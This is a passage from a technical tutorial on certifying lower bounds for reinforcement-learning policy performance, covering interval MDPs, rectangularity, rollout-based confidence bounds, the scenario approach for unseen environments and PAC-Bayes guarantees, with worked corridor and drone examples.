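In this example, the lowest probabilities add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to assign. The worst state gets 0.15 and the middle state gets the other 0.10. The expected value falls from 75 under the estimates to 65. No allowed distribution gives a lower value, because reducing it further would require moving probability from a better state to a worse one, which the intervals do not allow.

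### Why the worst case is chosen separately at each state

Researchers often describe the minimum as a move by "nature", an imaginary opponent who picks the transition probabilities. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if nature's choice at one state does not limit its choices at other states. It is (s, a)-rectangular if nature can also choose separately for each action. Interval MDPs have both properties.

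Rectangularity makes the worst case easy to compute because it turns nature's problem into an ordinary MDP, which Grand-Clément constructs explicitly. This MDP has the same states, nature's action at each state is a choice of transition probabilities, and nature's reward is the negative of the agent's. Standard algorithms for finding an optimal policy therefore also find the worst transition probabilities. An MDP has an optimal policy that does not change over time, so varying the probabilities during an episode cannot make the worst case any worse. The bound therefore also holds for an environment whose probabilities vary, as long as they stay inside the set.

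Without rectangularity, evaluating a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, even for convex sets, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* credits this result to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013). Grand-Clément gives a proof based on the problem of deciding whether a set of one-way roads between towns allows a round trip that visits every town exactly once.

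In the proof, the towns are states and nature assigns a probability to each road. The probabilities on the roads out of each town must add up to 1, as in any MDP, but so must those on the roads into each town, so nature cannot choose the probabilities for each town independently. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is in its starting town, so the worst case is the one that most delays its coming back. The average time to come back cannot exceed n steps, so the worst-case total discounted reward is at least 1/(1 − γⁿ). It equals that value only if the round trip exists, so anyone who could always compute the worst case could also solve the puzzle.

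Engineers usually avoid this problem by using a larger, rectangular set in place of one that links states. The bound stays valid because the larger set contains the original, but it can become much looser. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) gives the example of a drone in wind that may push it into an obstacle on its left or on its right, but is unlikely to do both.

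Suppose the drone hits the left obstacle with probability w and the right one with probability 0.2 − w, where w depends on the wind and lies between 0 and 0.2. Its chance of passing both is (1 − w)(0.8 + w), which is never below 0.8. A rectangular set allows a collision probability of 0.2 at each obstacle, so its bound is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

### The corridor with 500 trials

Suppose an engineer runs 100 trials at each of the corridor's five steps, and the agent succeeds in 90 of the 100 at every step. The estimated J is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The engineer could also run 100 whole rollouts, of which 59 succeed.

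| Data and method | 95% bound on J, Hoeffding | 95% bound on J, Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 100 trials at each step, separate intervals | 0.235 | 0.346 |
| The same 500 trials, pooled | 0.431 | 0.513 |
| 100 whole rollouts | 0.468 | 0.503 |

With separate intervals, each step gets an error rate of 0.01. Hoeffding's margin is then 0.152, so the lowest allowed success rate at each step is 0.748, and the bound is 0.748⁵ = 0.235. Using the full δ = 0.05 at every step would not be valid, and it would raise the result only to 0.284, so dividing δ is not the main reason the bound is so low.

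The main reason is that the calculation assumes all five estimates are too high by 0.152 at once. The trials at different steps are independent, so the chance of this is at most 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. The method guarantees that the intervals contain all the true probabilities 95% of the time, which is more than a bound on J requires. If one estimate is far too high and the others are about right, one interval is wrong but the bound on J still holds.

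If the engineer knows that all five steps have the same slip probability, she can pool their trials. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker call this parameter tying. The 500 trials then give a single interval with a margin of 0.055, so the lower bound on J is 0.845⁵ = 0.431. If the steps differ, the pooled bound can be false. For example, if four steps never fail and one fails half the time, the average success rate is still 0.9, but J is only 0.5. With 50,000 trials, the pooled Hoeffding bound would be about 0.57, which is higher than the true J.

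Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher bound from whole rollouts than from pooled single-step trials. Its margin allows for a standard deviation of up to 0.5, and the rollout results come close to that, at 0.49. Single-step results vary much less, so the margin is wider than necessary for them, and raising the success rate to the fifth power magnifies the excess. Clopper–Pearson does not have this excess, so with it pooling gives the higher bound.

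### Failures that need several faults

A model can provide much tighter bounds than rollouts when a rare failure consists of several more common events. Suppose a robot fails only if three faults occur one after another, each with probability 0.01, so its failure rate is one in a million episodes. If 30,000 rollouts include no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 100 in a million. An engineer could instead run 10,000 trials of each fault, starting the later ones from states where the earlier faults have already occurred. If each fault occurs in 100 of its trials, Clopper–Pearson bounds give a failure rate of at most 1.9 in a million.

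The smaller figure depends on the Markov assumption that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. Suppose that heat causes all three faults, but the state does not include temperature. On one day in ten, each fault has a probability of 0.1, and on other days there are no faults. Trials spread over many days would give an average fault rate of 0.01, but the robot would fail in one episode out of 10,000, which is 100 times the rate the model implies. Rollouts on randomly chosen days would still give a valid bound because they do not rely on this assumption.

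### How tight the bounds are in practice

With enough data, the bounds can be close to the true values. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker simulated up to a million trajectories in each test environment, pooled transitions that shared a parameter, and required 99.99% confidence for each environment. The table compares the lowest certified performance across environments with the lowest true performance.

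| Task | States | Transitions | True performance | Certified performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone reaches its target | 4,096 | 86,912 | 0.7110 | 0.7100 |
| Aircraft avoids a collision | 303 | 3,468 | 0.5949 | 0.5900 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle reaches its goal | 411 | 1,503 | 0.7854 | 0.7767 |
| Winnings in a betting game | 480 | 2,730 | 30.78 | 30.65 |

These models are small, and the simulator supplied as much data as the method needed. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) extends interval MDPs to continuous states by dividing the state space into regions. When an uncertain parameter makes the next state a range of possible points, the method gets the lower limit of the interval by counting the ranges that lie entirely inside a region, and the upper limit by counting those that at least touch the region.

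If the first bound is too loose, an engineer may collect more data and recalculate it. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that most earlier methods of this kind use the full δ in every round, which invalidates the guarantee, just as adding rollouts until a policy passes does. They divide δ among the state-action pairs once and use a confidence sequence for each pair, so the bounds remain valid however often the engineer checks them. In their tests estimating the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal, the method needed on average one-fiftieth as many samples as the previous best method.

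Their method requires a list of the possible next states for each action. Without one, or a minimum probability for every transition, no amount of data can guarantee anything about eventually reaching a goal. They give the example of tossing a coin until it lands heads. The chance of eventually seeing heads is 1 if the coin can land heads and 0 if it cannot, and no finite run of tails shows which kind of coin it is. With discounted rewards or a fixed time limit, a very unlikely transition has less effect on the result, so useful bounds are still possible.

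### Other uncertainty sets

Separate intervals for each transition probability are a poor choice when an action has many possible next states. Suppose 1,000 trials lead to 50 next states equally often. Hoeffding intervals with 95% joint confidence allow each probability to rise from 0.02 to 0.082, so the worst case can put all the probability on the 13 worst states, which moves about 75% of the total. Limiting the sum of the 50 absolute errors is much tighter. Weissman and co-authors proved an inequality in 2003 that limits this sum to 0.274 with 95% confidence, so the worst case can move only 14% of the probability.

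Grand-Clément lists other ways to measure the distance from the estimates, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kueffner and colleagues use a set based on how well each distribution explains the data. If every next state appears in the data, the worst distribution in their set gives state s′ a probability proportional to

(number of times s′ occurred) / (η + V(s′))

The states with the highest values lose the largest share of their probability. A simple search finds the number η that puts the distribution on the edge of the set.

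All these sets are rectangular if each state has its own limit. A single limit on the total error across states would prevent every estimate from being as wrong as possible at once. In the corridor, separate intervals based on a normal approximation give a bound of 0.39, while a comparable limit on the total squared error gives 0.46. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies sets with one overall limit. The hardness proof it discusses uses sets with many constraints, so it does not show that problems with only one constraint are equally hard.

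Another approach treats the transition probabilities as random, with an uncertain distribution. Grand-Clément shows that if the environment draws new probabilities independently at every step, only their averages affect the expected return, and the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. This reduction does not work if the environment draws the probabilities only once per episode. In the mixture of nine good corridors for every bad one, drawing a new slip probability at each step gives J = 0.82, while drawing one per episode gives 0.85.

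### Percentiles of a Bayesian posterior

A Bayesian method can avoid the assumption that every estimate is wrong at once. It draws many complete models from the posterior distribution, calculates the policy's expected return in each, and reports the fifth percentile. Under the posterior, there is a 95% chance that J is at least that high. Models in which all five steps of the corridor are much worse than they appeared are very rare in the posterior, so they barely affect the result.

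With a uniform prior on each step's success rate, 90 successes in 100 trials at each step give a posterior fifth percentile for J of about 0.49, more than twice the Hoeffding bound from separate intervals. This is a credible bound, so its error rate in a particular corridor need not be 5%. A prior that seems neutral about each transition can also be very pessimistic about a long task. Over five independent steps, this one implies an average J of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, before any data.

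### Lipschitz bounds for deterministic systems

Counting transitions does not work in a continuous environment, where the agent may never visit the same state twice. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues instead assume that the environment is deterministic and that an action has similar effects in nearby states. If the agent takes the same action in two states a distance d apart, the rewards differ by at most L_ρ·d and the next states are at most L_f·d apart. The engineer must know values for the Lipschitz constants L_ρ and L_f.

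The method bounds the return of a fixed sequence of T actions. For each step t, the engineer picks a recorded transition that uses the right action, with reward r_t. These transitions usually do not join up, so let d_t be the gap between the end of one and the start of the next. The first gap, d₀, is measured from the actual starting state. The bound is

L = Σ_t [ r_t − L_ρ (1 + L_f + … + L_f^(T−t−1)) d_t ]

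Each gap reduces the bound by the largest change it could cause in the current and all later rewards. An early gap reduces the bound more because its effects have longer to grow. Fonteneau and colleagues find the best chain of transitions with a shortest-path algorithm, whose running time grows with the square of the number of transitions. The bound has no δ because a deterministic system has no sampling error.

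Suppose each of 20 steps earns a recorded reward of 1, every gap is 0.01 and L_ρ is 1. The bound is then 17.9 out of 20 with L_f = 1, 9.8 with L_f = 1.2 and −179 with L_f = 1.5. The loss is at most proportional to the size of the largest unvisited region, but shrinking that region takes a lot of data when states have many dimensions. A grid with points 0.1 apart needs about 100 points for each action in two dimensions and about a million in six.

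The Lipschitz constants are also hard to establish because no finite data set can show that they are large enough, although two recorded transitions can show that a constant is too small. An abrupt change between two recorded states, such as a cliff edge, would make the bound false.

### Proofs when the dynamics are known

If the engineer knows the transition probabilities exactly, there is nothing to estimate, so no confidence level is needed. Probabilistic model checking can calculate the probability that a policy meets a formal requirement, such as reaching a target without entering a danger zone. If the return is 1 for meeting the requirement and 0 otherwise, as in the corridor, this probability equals J.

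Model checking needs much more computation as environments and requirements grow. According to Marzari and colleagues, checking a requirement about the order of events means combining the MDP with a second machine that tracks progress, and the combination can be exponentially larger than the original MDP. For continuous states, verification tools calculate a region that is certain to contain every state the policy could reach. This region includes more and more unreachable states as the episode continues, so the results become too conservative.

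A supermartingale certificate is a function W that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and does not increase on average when the agent takes a step from any other state. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever failing is at most the value of W in the starting state. This bound does not require listing the states or following them through time.

For example, suppose a robot walks near a cliff. Each step takes it one metre away from the edge with probability 0.8 and one metre closer with probability 0.2. Let W be 0.25ᵏ at a distance of k metres. W is 1 at the edge, and its average after one step is

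0.8 × 0.25ᵏ⁺¹ + 0.2 × 0.25ᵏ⁻¹ = 0.25ᵏ

so it does not increase. A robot that starts five metres away therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever falling. Truncated rollouts could not establish this.

The same approach can bound the return. Suppose that, for a bounded function F and every state s, F(s) is at most the expected value of r + γF(s′) under π. Applying this inequality repeatedly replaces F(s′) with the rewards that follow, so F(s) is at most the policy's expected return from s. If the engineer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, F is still a lower bound as long as the inequality holds for every member of the set.

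It is hard to find such a function and prove that the inequality holds at every state. Engineers often train a neural network to serve as the function. Marzari and colleagues, discussing related certificates from control theory, point out that the engineer then has to verify this network as well as the policy.

### Why checking single actions does not bound the return

Most verification tools for neural-network policies check one decision at a time. Of the methods that Marzari and colleagues compare, only three analyze more than one step. A typical check takes a set of similar observations, such as every noisy reading of an obstacle straight ahead, and proves that the policy never responds by moving forward.

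J depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which these checks do not include. In the corridor, a policy that always moves right chooses the best action in every state and would pass any sensible check, but its expected return is 0.59 if the slip probability is 0.1 and 0.17 if it is 0.3. A policy can also avoid bad actions without earning reward, like a robot that avoids the obstacle by turning in circles and never reaches its goal.

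To get from single steps to a bound on the return, the engineer needs a model of what happens after each action. If the model's chance of failure is at most 0.001 per step from every safe state, the policy survives 1,000 steps with probability at least 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

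## Bounds for environments not seen in testing

Each deployment often puts a policy in a new environment. A delivery drone, for example, flies in different wind every day. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) trained agents in a limited number of environments and then tested them, without further learning, in new ones from the same distribution. Agents that performed perfectly in training could still fail dangerously in the new environments.

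Suppose an engineer draws N test environments independently from an unknown distribution D and runs a fixed policy π in each. The engineer wants to bound the violation risk ε, the probability that π's expected return J in the next environment falls below the threshold B. The N environments reveal only part of D, and a limited number of rollouts gives only an estimate of J in each one. The engineer must fix the policy before drawing the test environments, so policies trained on those environments need the different bounds in the next section.

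### When J is known in each sampled environment

Suppose first that the engineer knows J exactly in all N environments, and that every J is at least B. If the violation risk were ε, the chance of this would be (1 − ε)ᴺ. The bound is the value of ε that makes this chance equal to δ:

(1 − ε)ᴺ = δ

With N = 300 environments and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.015. The bound is the Clopper–Pearson bound with environments in place of rollouts. If no violations occur, certifying a risk of 0.05 at 99% confidence takes 90 environments, a risk of 0.01 takes 459, and a risk of 0.001 takes 4,603.

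If k of the N environments fall below B, the bound is the solution of

Pr[ Bin(N, ε) ≤ k ] = δ

In the mixture of nine good corridors (J = 0.90) for every bad one (J = 0.33), a sample of 300 contains about 30 bad corridors. With a threshold of B = 0.9, the certified risk is about 0.15, compared with a true risk of 0.1. With B = 0.3, no corridor falls below the threshold and the certified risk is 0.015, but the engineer has guaranteed only poor performance.

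### The scenario approach

These formulas assume that the engineer chose B before seeing the data. Often it is more convenient to let the data determine B, for instance by using the lowest J in the sample. The scenario approach, which Campi and Garatti developed for optimisation under uncertainty, justifies this. It finds the best solution that satisfies the constraints from N randomly drawn scenarios, then bounds the probability that a new scenario violates that solution. Here each environment is a scenario, and the problem is to find the largest guarantee x that satisfies

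x ≤ J₁, x ≤ J₂, …, x ≤ J_N

The solution is the lowest J in the sample. To bound its risk, let q be the value that J falls below in a fraction ε of all environments. The lowest J has a violation risk above ε only if it exceeds q, which requires J to exceed q in all N sampled environments. This has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ, so the formula is the same as for a fixed B.

One unusually bad environment can make this guarantee very low, so the engineer can decide in advance to discard the k worst environments and use the lowest J among the rest. The risk then exceeds ε only if at most k of the N environments fall below q, so the bound is again the solution of Pr[Bin(N, ε) ≤ k] = δ. With 300 environments and 99% confidence, discarding five raises the certified risk from 0.015 to 0.043, and discarding ten raises it to 0.066. The discarded environments still count as violations in the formula, so the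 engineer accepts a higher risk in return for a higher guarantee.

If an engineer looks at the results for zero, five and ten discards and then picks the most attractive one, the bounds need a small correction. Dividing δ by three makes all three certificates valid together and raises the risk bound for five discards from 0.043 to 0.048.

Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for MDPs outside the training set but from the same distribution. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, this analysis treats the policy's performance in each sampled environment as known exactly. Rickard and colleagues also assume that the sampled MDPs are fully known, and use the scenario approach to bound the probability that a new MDP violates a formal requirement. An earlier scenario method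 by Badings and co-authors guarantees only that a suitable policy exists for a new environment. To use that guarantee, the engineer would have to identify the new environment's parameters and calculate a policy for it.

### Adding the estimation error

In practice the engineer has only a lower confidence bound on J in each environment. Let β be the probability that such a bound is too high. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker extended the scenario approach to this case. They learn a separate interval MDP for each environment, derive a lower bound from each, and use the lowest of the N bounds as their guarantee B.

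Requiring all N bounds to be correct can leave too little confidence in the result. With β = 0.0001 and N = 300, the chance that they are all correct is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97.0%, which is below the 99% confidence the engineer wants even before allowing for the limited number of environments. Drawing more environments lowers this chance further, because each one adds another bound that could be wrong.

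Schnitzer, Abate and Parker require only K of the N bounds to be correct. With K = 299, this has a probability of 99.956%, so most of the permitted 1% error is still available for the scenario step. The engineer does not know which bound might be wrong, so the proof treats N − K environments as if they had been discarded. The risk bound is the solution of

Pr[ Bin(N, 1 − β) ≥ K ] − (1 − δ) = Pr[ Bin(N, ε) ≤ N − K ]

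The left-hand side is the error that remains after allowing for the chance that fewer than K bounds are correct. The right-hand side is the usual formula with N − K discards. The guarantee B is still the lowest of all N lower bounds, because the engineer cannot tell which bounds to leave out.

For N = 300, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, K = 299 gives ε = 0.022 and K = 298 gives 0.028. The best K depends only on N, β and δ, so the engineer can search for it without affecting the confidence level.

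Making each bound stricter also works. With β = 0.00001, all 300 bounds are correct with probability 99.7%, and K = 300 gives ε = 0.016. If the bounds come from Hoeffding's inequality, the smaller β widens their margins by only 12%.

### Tests on six finite models

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker tested the method on six standard problems. For most, they drew 600 environments and used 300 to train the policy and 300 for verification. The Firewire problem, a model of a network protocol, had 150 verification environments. They set β to 0.0001 and δ to 0.01.

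In the drone problem, the policy has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Fifteen parameters determine how likely the drone is to drift at different positions, and each environment has its own random values for them. The certified success probability was 0.7100, close to the true worst case of 0.7110. Under the certificate, the risk that the policy's success probability would fall below the certified level in a new environment was no more than 0.027. When the policy was tested in 1,000 new environments, this happened in 0.3% of them.

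The table shows the certified risks for the five problems with 300 verification environments, the values they would have if J were known exactly, and the range of risks measured in fresh environments.

| Environments discarded | Certified risk | Bound if J were known exactly | Measured risk, drone | Measured risk, all five problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.002 to 0.005 |
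| 5 | 0.052 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.016 to 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.057 | 0.026 to 0.057 |

The certified risk of 0.027 is nine times the measured risk, mostly because the bound must hold with 99% confidence. On average, the chance that a new environment is worse than the worst of 300 is 1 in 301, or 0.0033, which is close to the measured risks. But a bound that is right for 99% of samples has to allow for samples that happen to contain unusually few bad environments, so it could not be below 0.015 even if J were known exactly. The relative gap is smaller after discards because the bound then depends on several bad environments instead of one.

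With 150 environments, the Firewire certificate has a risk of 0.055, about twice as high, although its measured risk was only 0.004.

The risk bound does not measure how well a policy performs, so an engineer has to read it together with the guaranteed level B. In one example, a vehicle must reach a goal while communicating over unreliable channels. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had a worst-case success probability of only 0.0002 on this task, but its risk bound was 0.027, the same as for a policy with a certified success probability of 0.7767.

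### A tighter calculation

The difference between 0.015 and 0.022, the lowest value the theorem gives at β = 0.0001, comes from the method of proof, and a more direct argument removes almost all of it. An incorrect lower bound matters only if it allows a bad environment, one with J below B, to pass. In any bad environment, the chance of this is at most β. If the violation risk is ε, each sampled environment therefore has a probability of at least ε(1 − β) of being bad and failing the test. The chance that all N pass is at most

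( 1 − ε(1 − β) )ᴺ

Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = (1 − δ^(1/N)) / (1 − β)

For N = 300, β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.0152, the same to four decimal places as when J is known. With k discards, the engineer solves the known-J formula and divides the result by 1 − β. The same argument applies when the lowest lower bound sets the guarantee, except that the level q replaces B. The argument requires that data from different environments be independent and that each lower bound have an error rate of at most β, whichever environment it comes from.

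This calculation also shows that the individual bounds do not need such high confidence. With β = 0.05, ε rises only to 0.016, although about 15 of the 300 bounds could be wrong. Hoeffding margins are 43% narrower at β = 0.05 than at β = 0.0001, so the same number of rollouts is enough to certify a higher B.

### Replacing the model with rollouts

Interval MDPs require a finite list of states. Schnitzer and colleagues removed this requirement in 2026 by calculating the lower bound in each environment directly from rollouts, using the formulas for a single environment. The environments can then have continuous states and differ in their rewards and goals as well as their dynamics.

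In this version the engineer fixes B in advance and counts the lower bounds that fall below it. If there are k of them, the certified risk is the solution of

Pr[ Bin(N − k, 1 − β) ≥ K ] − (1 − δ/(N + 1)) = Pr[ Bin(N, ε) ≤ N − K ]

The first term counts only the N − k environments that passed, because a bad bound can't have caused a pass in the others. Since k depends on the data, the best K does too. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore divide δ among the N + 1 possible values of K, so the result is valid whichever one the engineer picks.

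They tested the method in four domains with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01.

| Domain | What differs between environments | What each rollout measures | Bound in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeWorld, a grid with two slippery bridges | slip probability on each bridge | whether the agent reaches the goal | Clopper–Pearson |
| Cheetah, a simulated running robot | mass and body size | return from 0 to 1,000 | empirical Bernstein |
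| Walker, a simulated two-legged robot | mass and body size | return from 0 to 1,000 | empirical Bernstein |
| Zones, a robot that navigates between coloured areas | which areas to reach and avoid, and in what order | whether the robot follows the instruction | Clopper–Pearson |

Zones illustrates the two layers of randomness. The positions of the coloured areas change in every rollout, so J averages over them for a given instruction. The instruction stays the same within an environment and changes only when the engineer draws a new environment.

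Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 environments with 1,000 rollouts each for BridgeWorld. For the other domains, they used between 50 environments with 100 rollouts each and 200 with 1,000 each. They repeated each test with ten random seeds and compared the certificates with reference values from ten million trajectories per domain. For every threshold B, they plotted the certified fraction of environments that reach B against the fraction measured in the reference data.

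The certified values were below the measured ones in all four domains, as lower bounds should be, and followed them closely. In BridgeWorld, one policy always crosses the left bridge, where the slip probability is between 0.2 and 0.3, and another always crosses the right bridge, where it is between 0 and 0.2. The certified value was correctly higher for the right-hand policy. Calculating a certificate took about a hundredth of a second.

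Schnitzer and colleagues describe the certificates as particularly tight at high levels of safety, but the theorem limits the level of safety they can certify. The next table gives the largest fraction of environments that can be certified to reach B if every sampled environment passes.

| Sampled environments | Theorem with K | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
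| 200 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With 200 environments, the theorem cannot give a bound on the violation risk below about 0.07, however good the policy is. The bound is this high mostly because the theorem divides δ by 201. Without that division, the same equation would give 0.033. The direct calculation gives 0.023 and does not use K. It is valid for a fixed B with any number of failures, so an engineer can use it on the same data.

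### Learned models compared with rollouts

Interval MDPs and rollouts give different lower bounds from the same data. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that certificates based on interval MDPs depend on the complexity of the learned model, whereas rollout bounds do not depend on the number of states.

Suppose the corridor's slip probability is 0.02 and 1,000 rollouts produce 904 successes, a rate close to the true J of 0.90. At β = 0.0001, Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of about 0.86. An interval MDP with a separate interval for each of the five steps gives about 0.79, because it is calculated as if all five estimates were too high at once. For B = 0.8, this corridor would pass with the rollout bound, but an engineer using the interval MDP would count it as a violation.

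If the engineer knows that the slip probability is the same at every step and pools the counts, the interval MDP also gives about 0.86. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker used this kind of knowledge in the tests reported above, which helps explain why their certified levels were so close to the true ones. Models also still have an advantage for rare failures that require a combination of individually more common faults, since 1,000 rollouts may not include any such failure.

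The choice between rollout formulas matters most when there are few rollouts. In Cheetah and Walker, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone subtracts 233 points out of 1,000 with 100 rollouts, 77 with 300 and 23 with 1,000. As in the earlier comparison of these formulas, Schnitzer and colleagues found that empirical Bernstein was usually the tightest bound with many rollouts, while a bound similar to Anderson's was often competitive with few.

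### More environments or more rollouts

Extra rollouts raise the lower bound in each environment, so fewer good environments have bounds below B. Only extra environments reduce the uncertainty about D. With 50 environments that all pass, the certified risk at 99% confidence is at least 0.088, even if the engineer knows J exactly in each.

Suppose an engineer can run at most 100,000 rollouts in the mixture of good and bad corridors and wants to certify B = 0.8. The true violation risk is 0.1. The table gives typical results from the direct calculation with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01.

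| Environments | Rollouts in each | Environments whose lower bound is below 0.8 | Certified risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 871 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 250 | 121 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 500 | 20 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.36 |

With 100 rollouts each, corridors need at least 94 successes to pass, and only 14% of the good ones do. The engineer has plenty of environments but cannot identify most of the good ones. With 500 rollouts each, nearly all the good corridors pass. Further rollouts bring little benefit and leave fewer environments, which makes the certificate worse.

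A sensible plan is therefore to run just enough rollouts for the good environments to pass reliably, and to use the rest of the budget on new environments. The number of rollouts depends mainly on how far the policy's typical J is above B. With Hoeffding's inequality and β = 0.0001, a margin of 0.1 takes 461 rollouts, and a margin of 0.05 takes 1,842. The engineer can estimate the typical J from a small pilot test, as long as the pilot environments do not count towards the certificate.

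Raising β favours testing more environments with fewer rollouts in each. With β = 0.05, 250 rollouts per environment are enough for nearly all the good corridors to pass, and 400 environments give a certified risk of 0.15 instead of 0.36. The theorem with K gives a weaker bound of about 0.29 at this β, because it allows for nearly 40 incorrect bounds.

The table assumes that every rollout takes the same time and that changing the environment takes none. This is roughly true in a simulator, where changing a robot's mass takes no longer than starting another episode. With a real drone, a new environment may mean waiting for another day's weather, while further flights on the same day take little time. It then makes sense to fly more times per day than the table suggests, although the number of days still limits how low the certified risk can be.

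### Why pooled rollouts mislead

Treating the rollouts from all the environments as one large sample can make the lower bound false far more often than its confidence level allows. Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 rollouts in each of ten corridors from the mixture. There is a 35% chance that all ten corridors are good. The success rate is then about 0.904, and the Clopper–Pearson formula with 10,000 rollouts gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.90. The true average over corridors is 0.85, so the bound is false in more than a third of data sets instead of at most 5%.

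The formula fails because rollouts in the same corridor share a slip probability. They are independent once the corridor is fixed, but the first few already show whether it is good or bad, and the rest mostly confirm it. With N environments and m rollouts in each, the variance of the overall average is

(variance of J between environments) / N + (average variance within an environment) / (Nm)

More rollouts in the same corridors reduce only the second term. In the mixture, the variance is 0.030 between corridors and 0.100 within them. With ten corridors and 1,000 rollouts in each, the average has a standard deviation of 0.055, while the pooled formula gives 0.0036. The 10,000 rollouts give as precise an estimate of the average as 43 rollouts, each in a different corridor.

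The same problem arises if the test environments are not independent draws. If the wind changes little during a day, 300 drone flights over ten days provide at most ten independent environments, and fewer if windy days tend to follow one another.

The threshold bound avoids the error by counting each environment once. If all ten corridors have lower bounds above 0.8, the violation risk is at most 0.26, with 95% confidence. This is a much weaker claim than the pooled bound appears to support, but it is true in this example, where the actual risk is 0.1.

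## Bounds for policies trained on the same data

The violation-risk bounds for new environments require the engineer to fix the policy before drawing the test environments. An engineer with few environments may want to train on all of them and still get a guarantee. Suppose a large network learns to recognise each of 1,000 training environments and follow a memorised route through it. It never collides in training, so the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a success rate of at least 99.5% with 99% confidence, but the network might collide in every new environment.

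Ghoddousi Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2024), in *A PAC-Bayesian Framework for Optimal Control with Stability Guarantees*, give a milder example. They trained a controller with 864 parameters to steer two simulated robots through a narrow gap from 30 random starting states. The robots never collided when started from those 30 states, but they did when started from 5.8% of 500 new ones.

Training favours policies that happen to do well on the sample, which creates the same selection bias as testing 20 policies and reporting the best. With 50 candidates, the engineer can correct for this by dividing δ by 50, which raises Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01 from 0.048 to 0.065. A neural network has far too many possible weight settings to divide δ equally among them. PAC-Bayes theory in effect gives larger shares of δ to policies that the engineer considers plausible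 in advance.

### The prior, the posterior and the penalty

The engineer first chooses a prior μ, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at the data. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior ρ. Despite the names, ρ does not have to come from Bayes' rule, and the bound is valid even if μ is a poor guess. To act, the robot draws a policy at random from ρ.

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied this theory to robots that must work in new environments. They assume N training environments drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and a cost between 0 and 1 in each, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments,

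true expected cost ≤ training cost + √( [ KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / 2N )

- The true expected cost is the average over new environments and over policies drawn from ρ.
- The training cost is the average over the N training environments and over policies drawn from ρ.
- KL(ρ‖μ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln( ρ(π)/μ(π) ) over policies drawn from ρ. It is 0 if ρ equals μ, and it grows as ρ concentrates on policies with a low prior probability.
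- ln(2√N/δ) allows for an unlucky sample of environments.

If the return is 1 minus the cost, then 1 minus the right-hand side is a lower bound on the mean return over the environment distribution.

For KL = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75 and the penalty is √(18.75 / 2,000), or about 0.097. If policies drawn from the posterior collide in 5% of training environments on average, they collide in at most 14.7% of new ones on average. With KL = 100, the penalty would be 0.233. A KL of 10 corresponds to picking one policy from about 22,000 equally likely ones. If the prior gives each network weight a standard deviation of 0.1, shifting 20 weights by 0.1 each adds 10 to the KL.

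### Why the bound holds for every posterior

Let ĉ(π) be the average cost of policy π in the training environments and c(π) its true expected cost. The proof measures the gap between them with

kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln( (1 − a)/(1 − b) )

It has four steps:

1. For a single policy fixed in advance, exp( N kl(ĉ(π)‖c(π)) ) averages at most 2√N over possible data sets. Maurer proved this in 2004 for N of at least 8.
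2. The prior does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds for policies drawn from μ. By Markov's inequality, the average of this quantity over μ is at most 2√N/δ in all but a fraction δ of data sets.
3. For any function f and any posterior ρ, the average of f over ρ is at most KL(ρ‖μ) + ln E_μ[e^f]. This is the change-of-measure inequality. With f = N kl(ĉ‖c), it limits the average of kl(ĉ‖c) over ρ to ( KL(ρ‖μ) + ln(2√N/δ) ) / N.
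4. Because kl is convex, the same limit applies to the kl between the training cost and the true expected cost of ρ. Since kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)², taking a square root gives the bound.

The inequality in step 2 involves the prior but not the posterior, so when it holds, the bound holds for every posterior at once. The engineer can therefore train in any way and compare many posteriors without adjusting δ. Step 2 fails if the engineer chooses the prior after looking at the data.

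The engineer can get a tighter bound by stopping before the square root and finding the largest true cost b for which kl(training cost‖b) is within the limit from step 3. In the example with a training cost of 5%, this lowers the bound from 14.7% to 10.4%. Majumdar and colleagues train with the square-root form because it is easier to minimise, then report the tighter bound.

### Guarantees for obstacle avoidance, grasping and a drone

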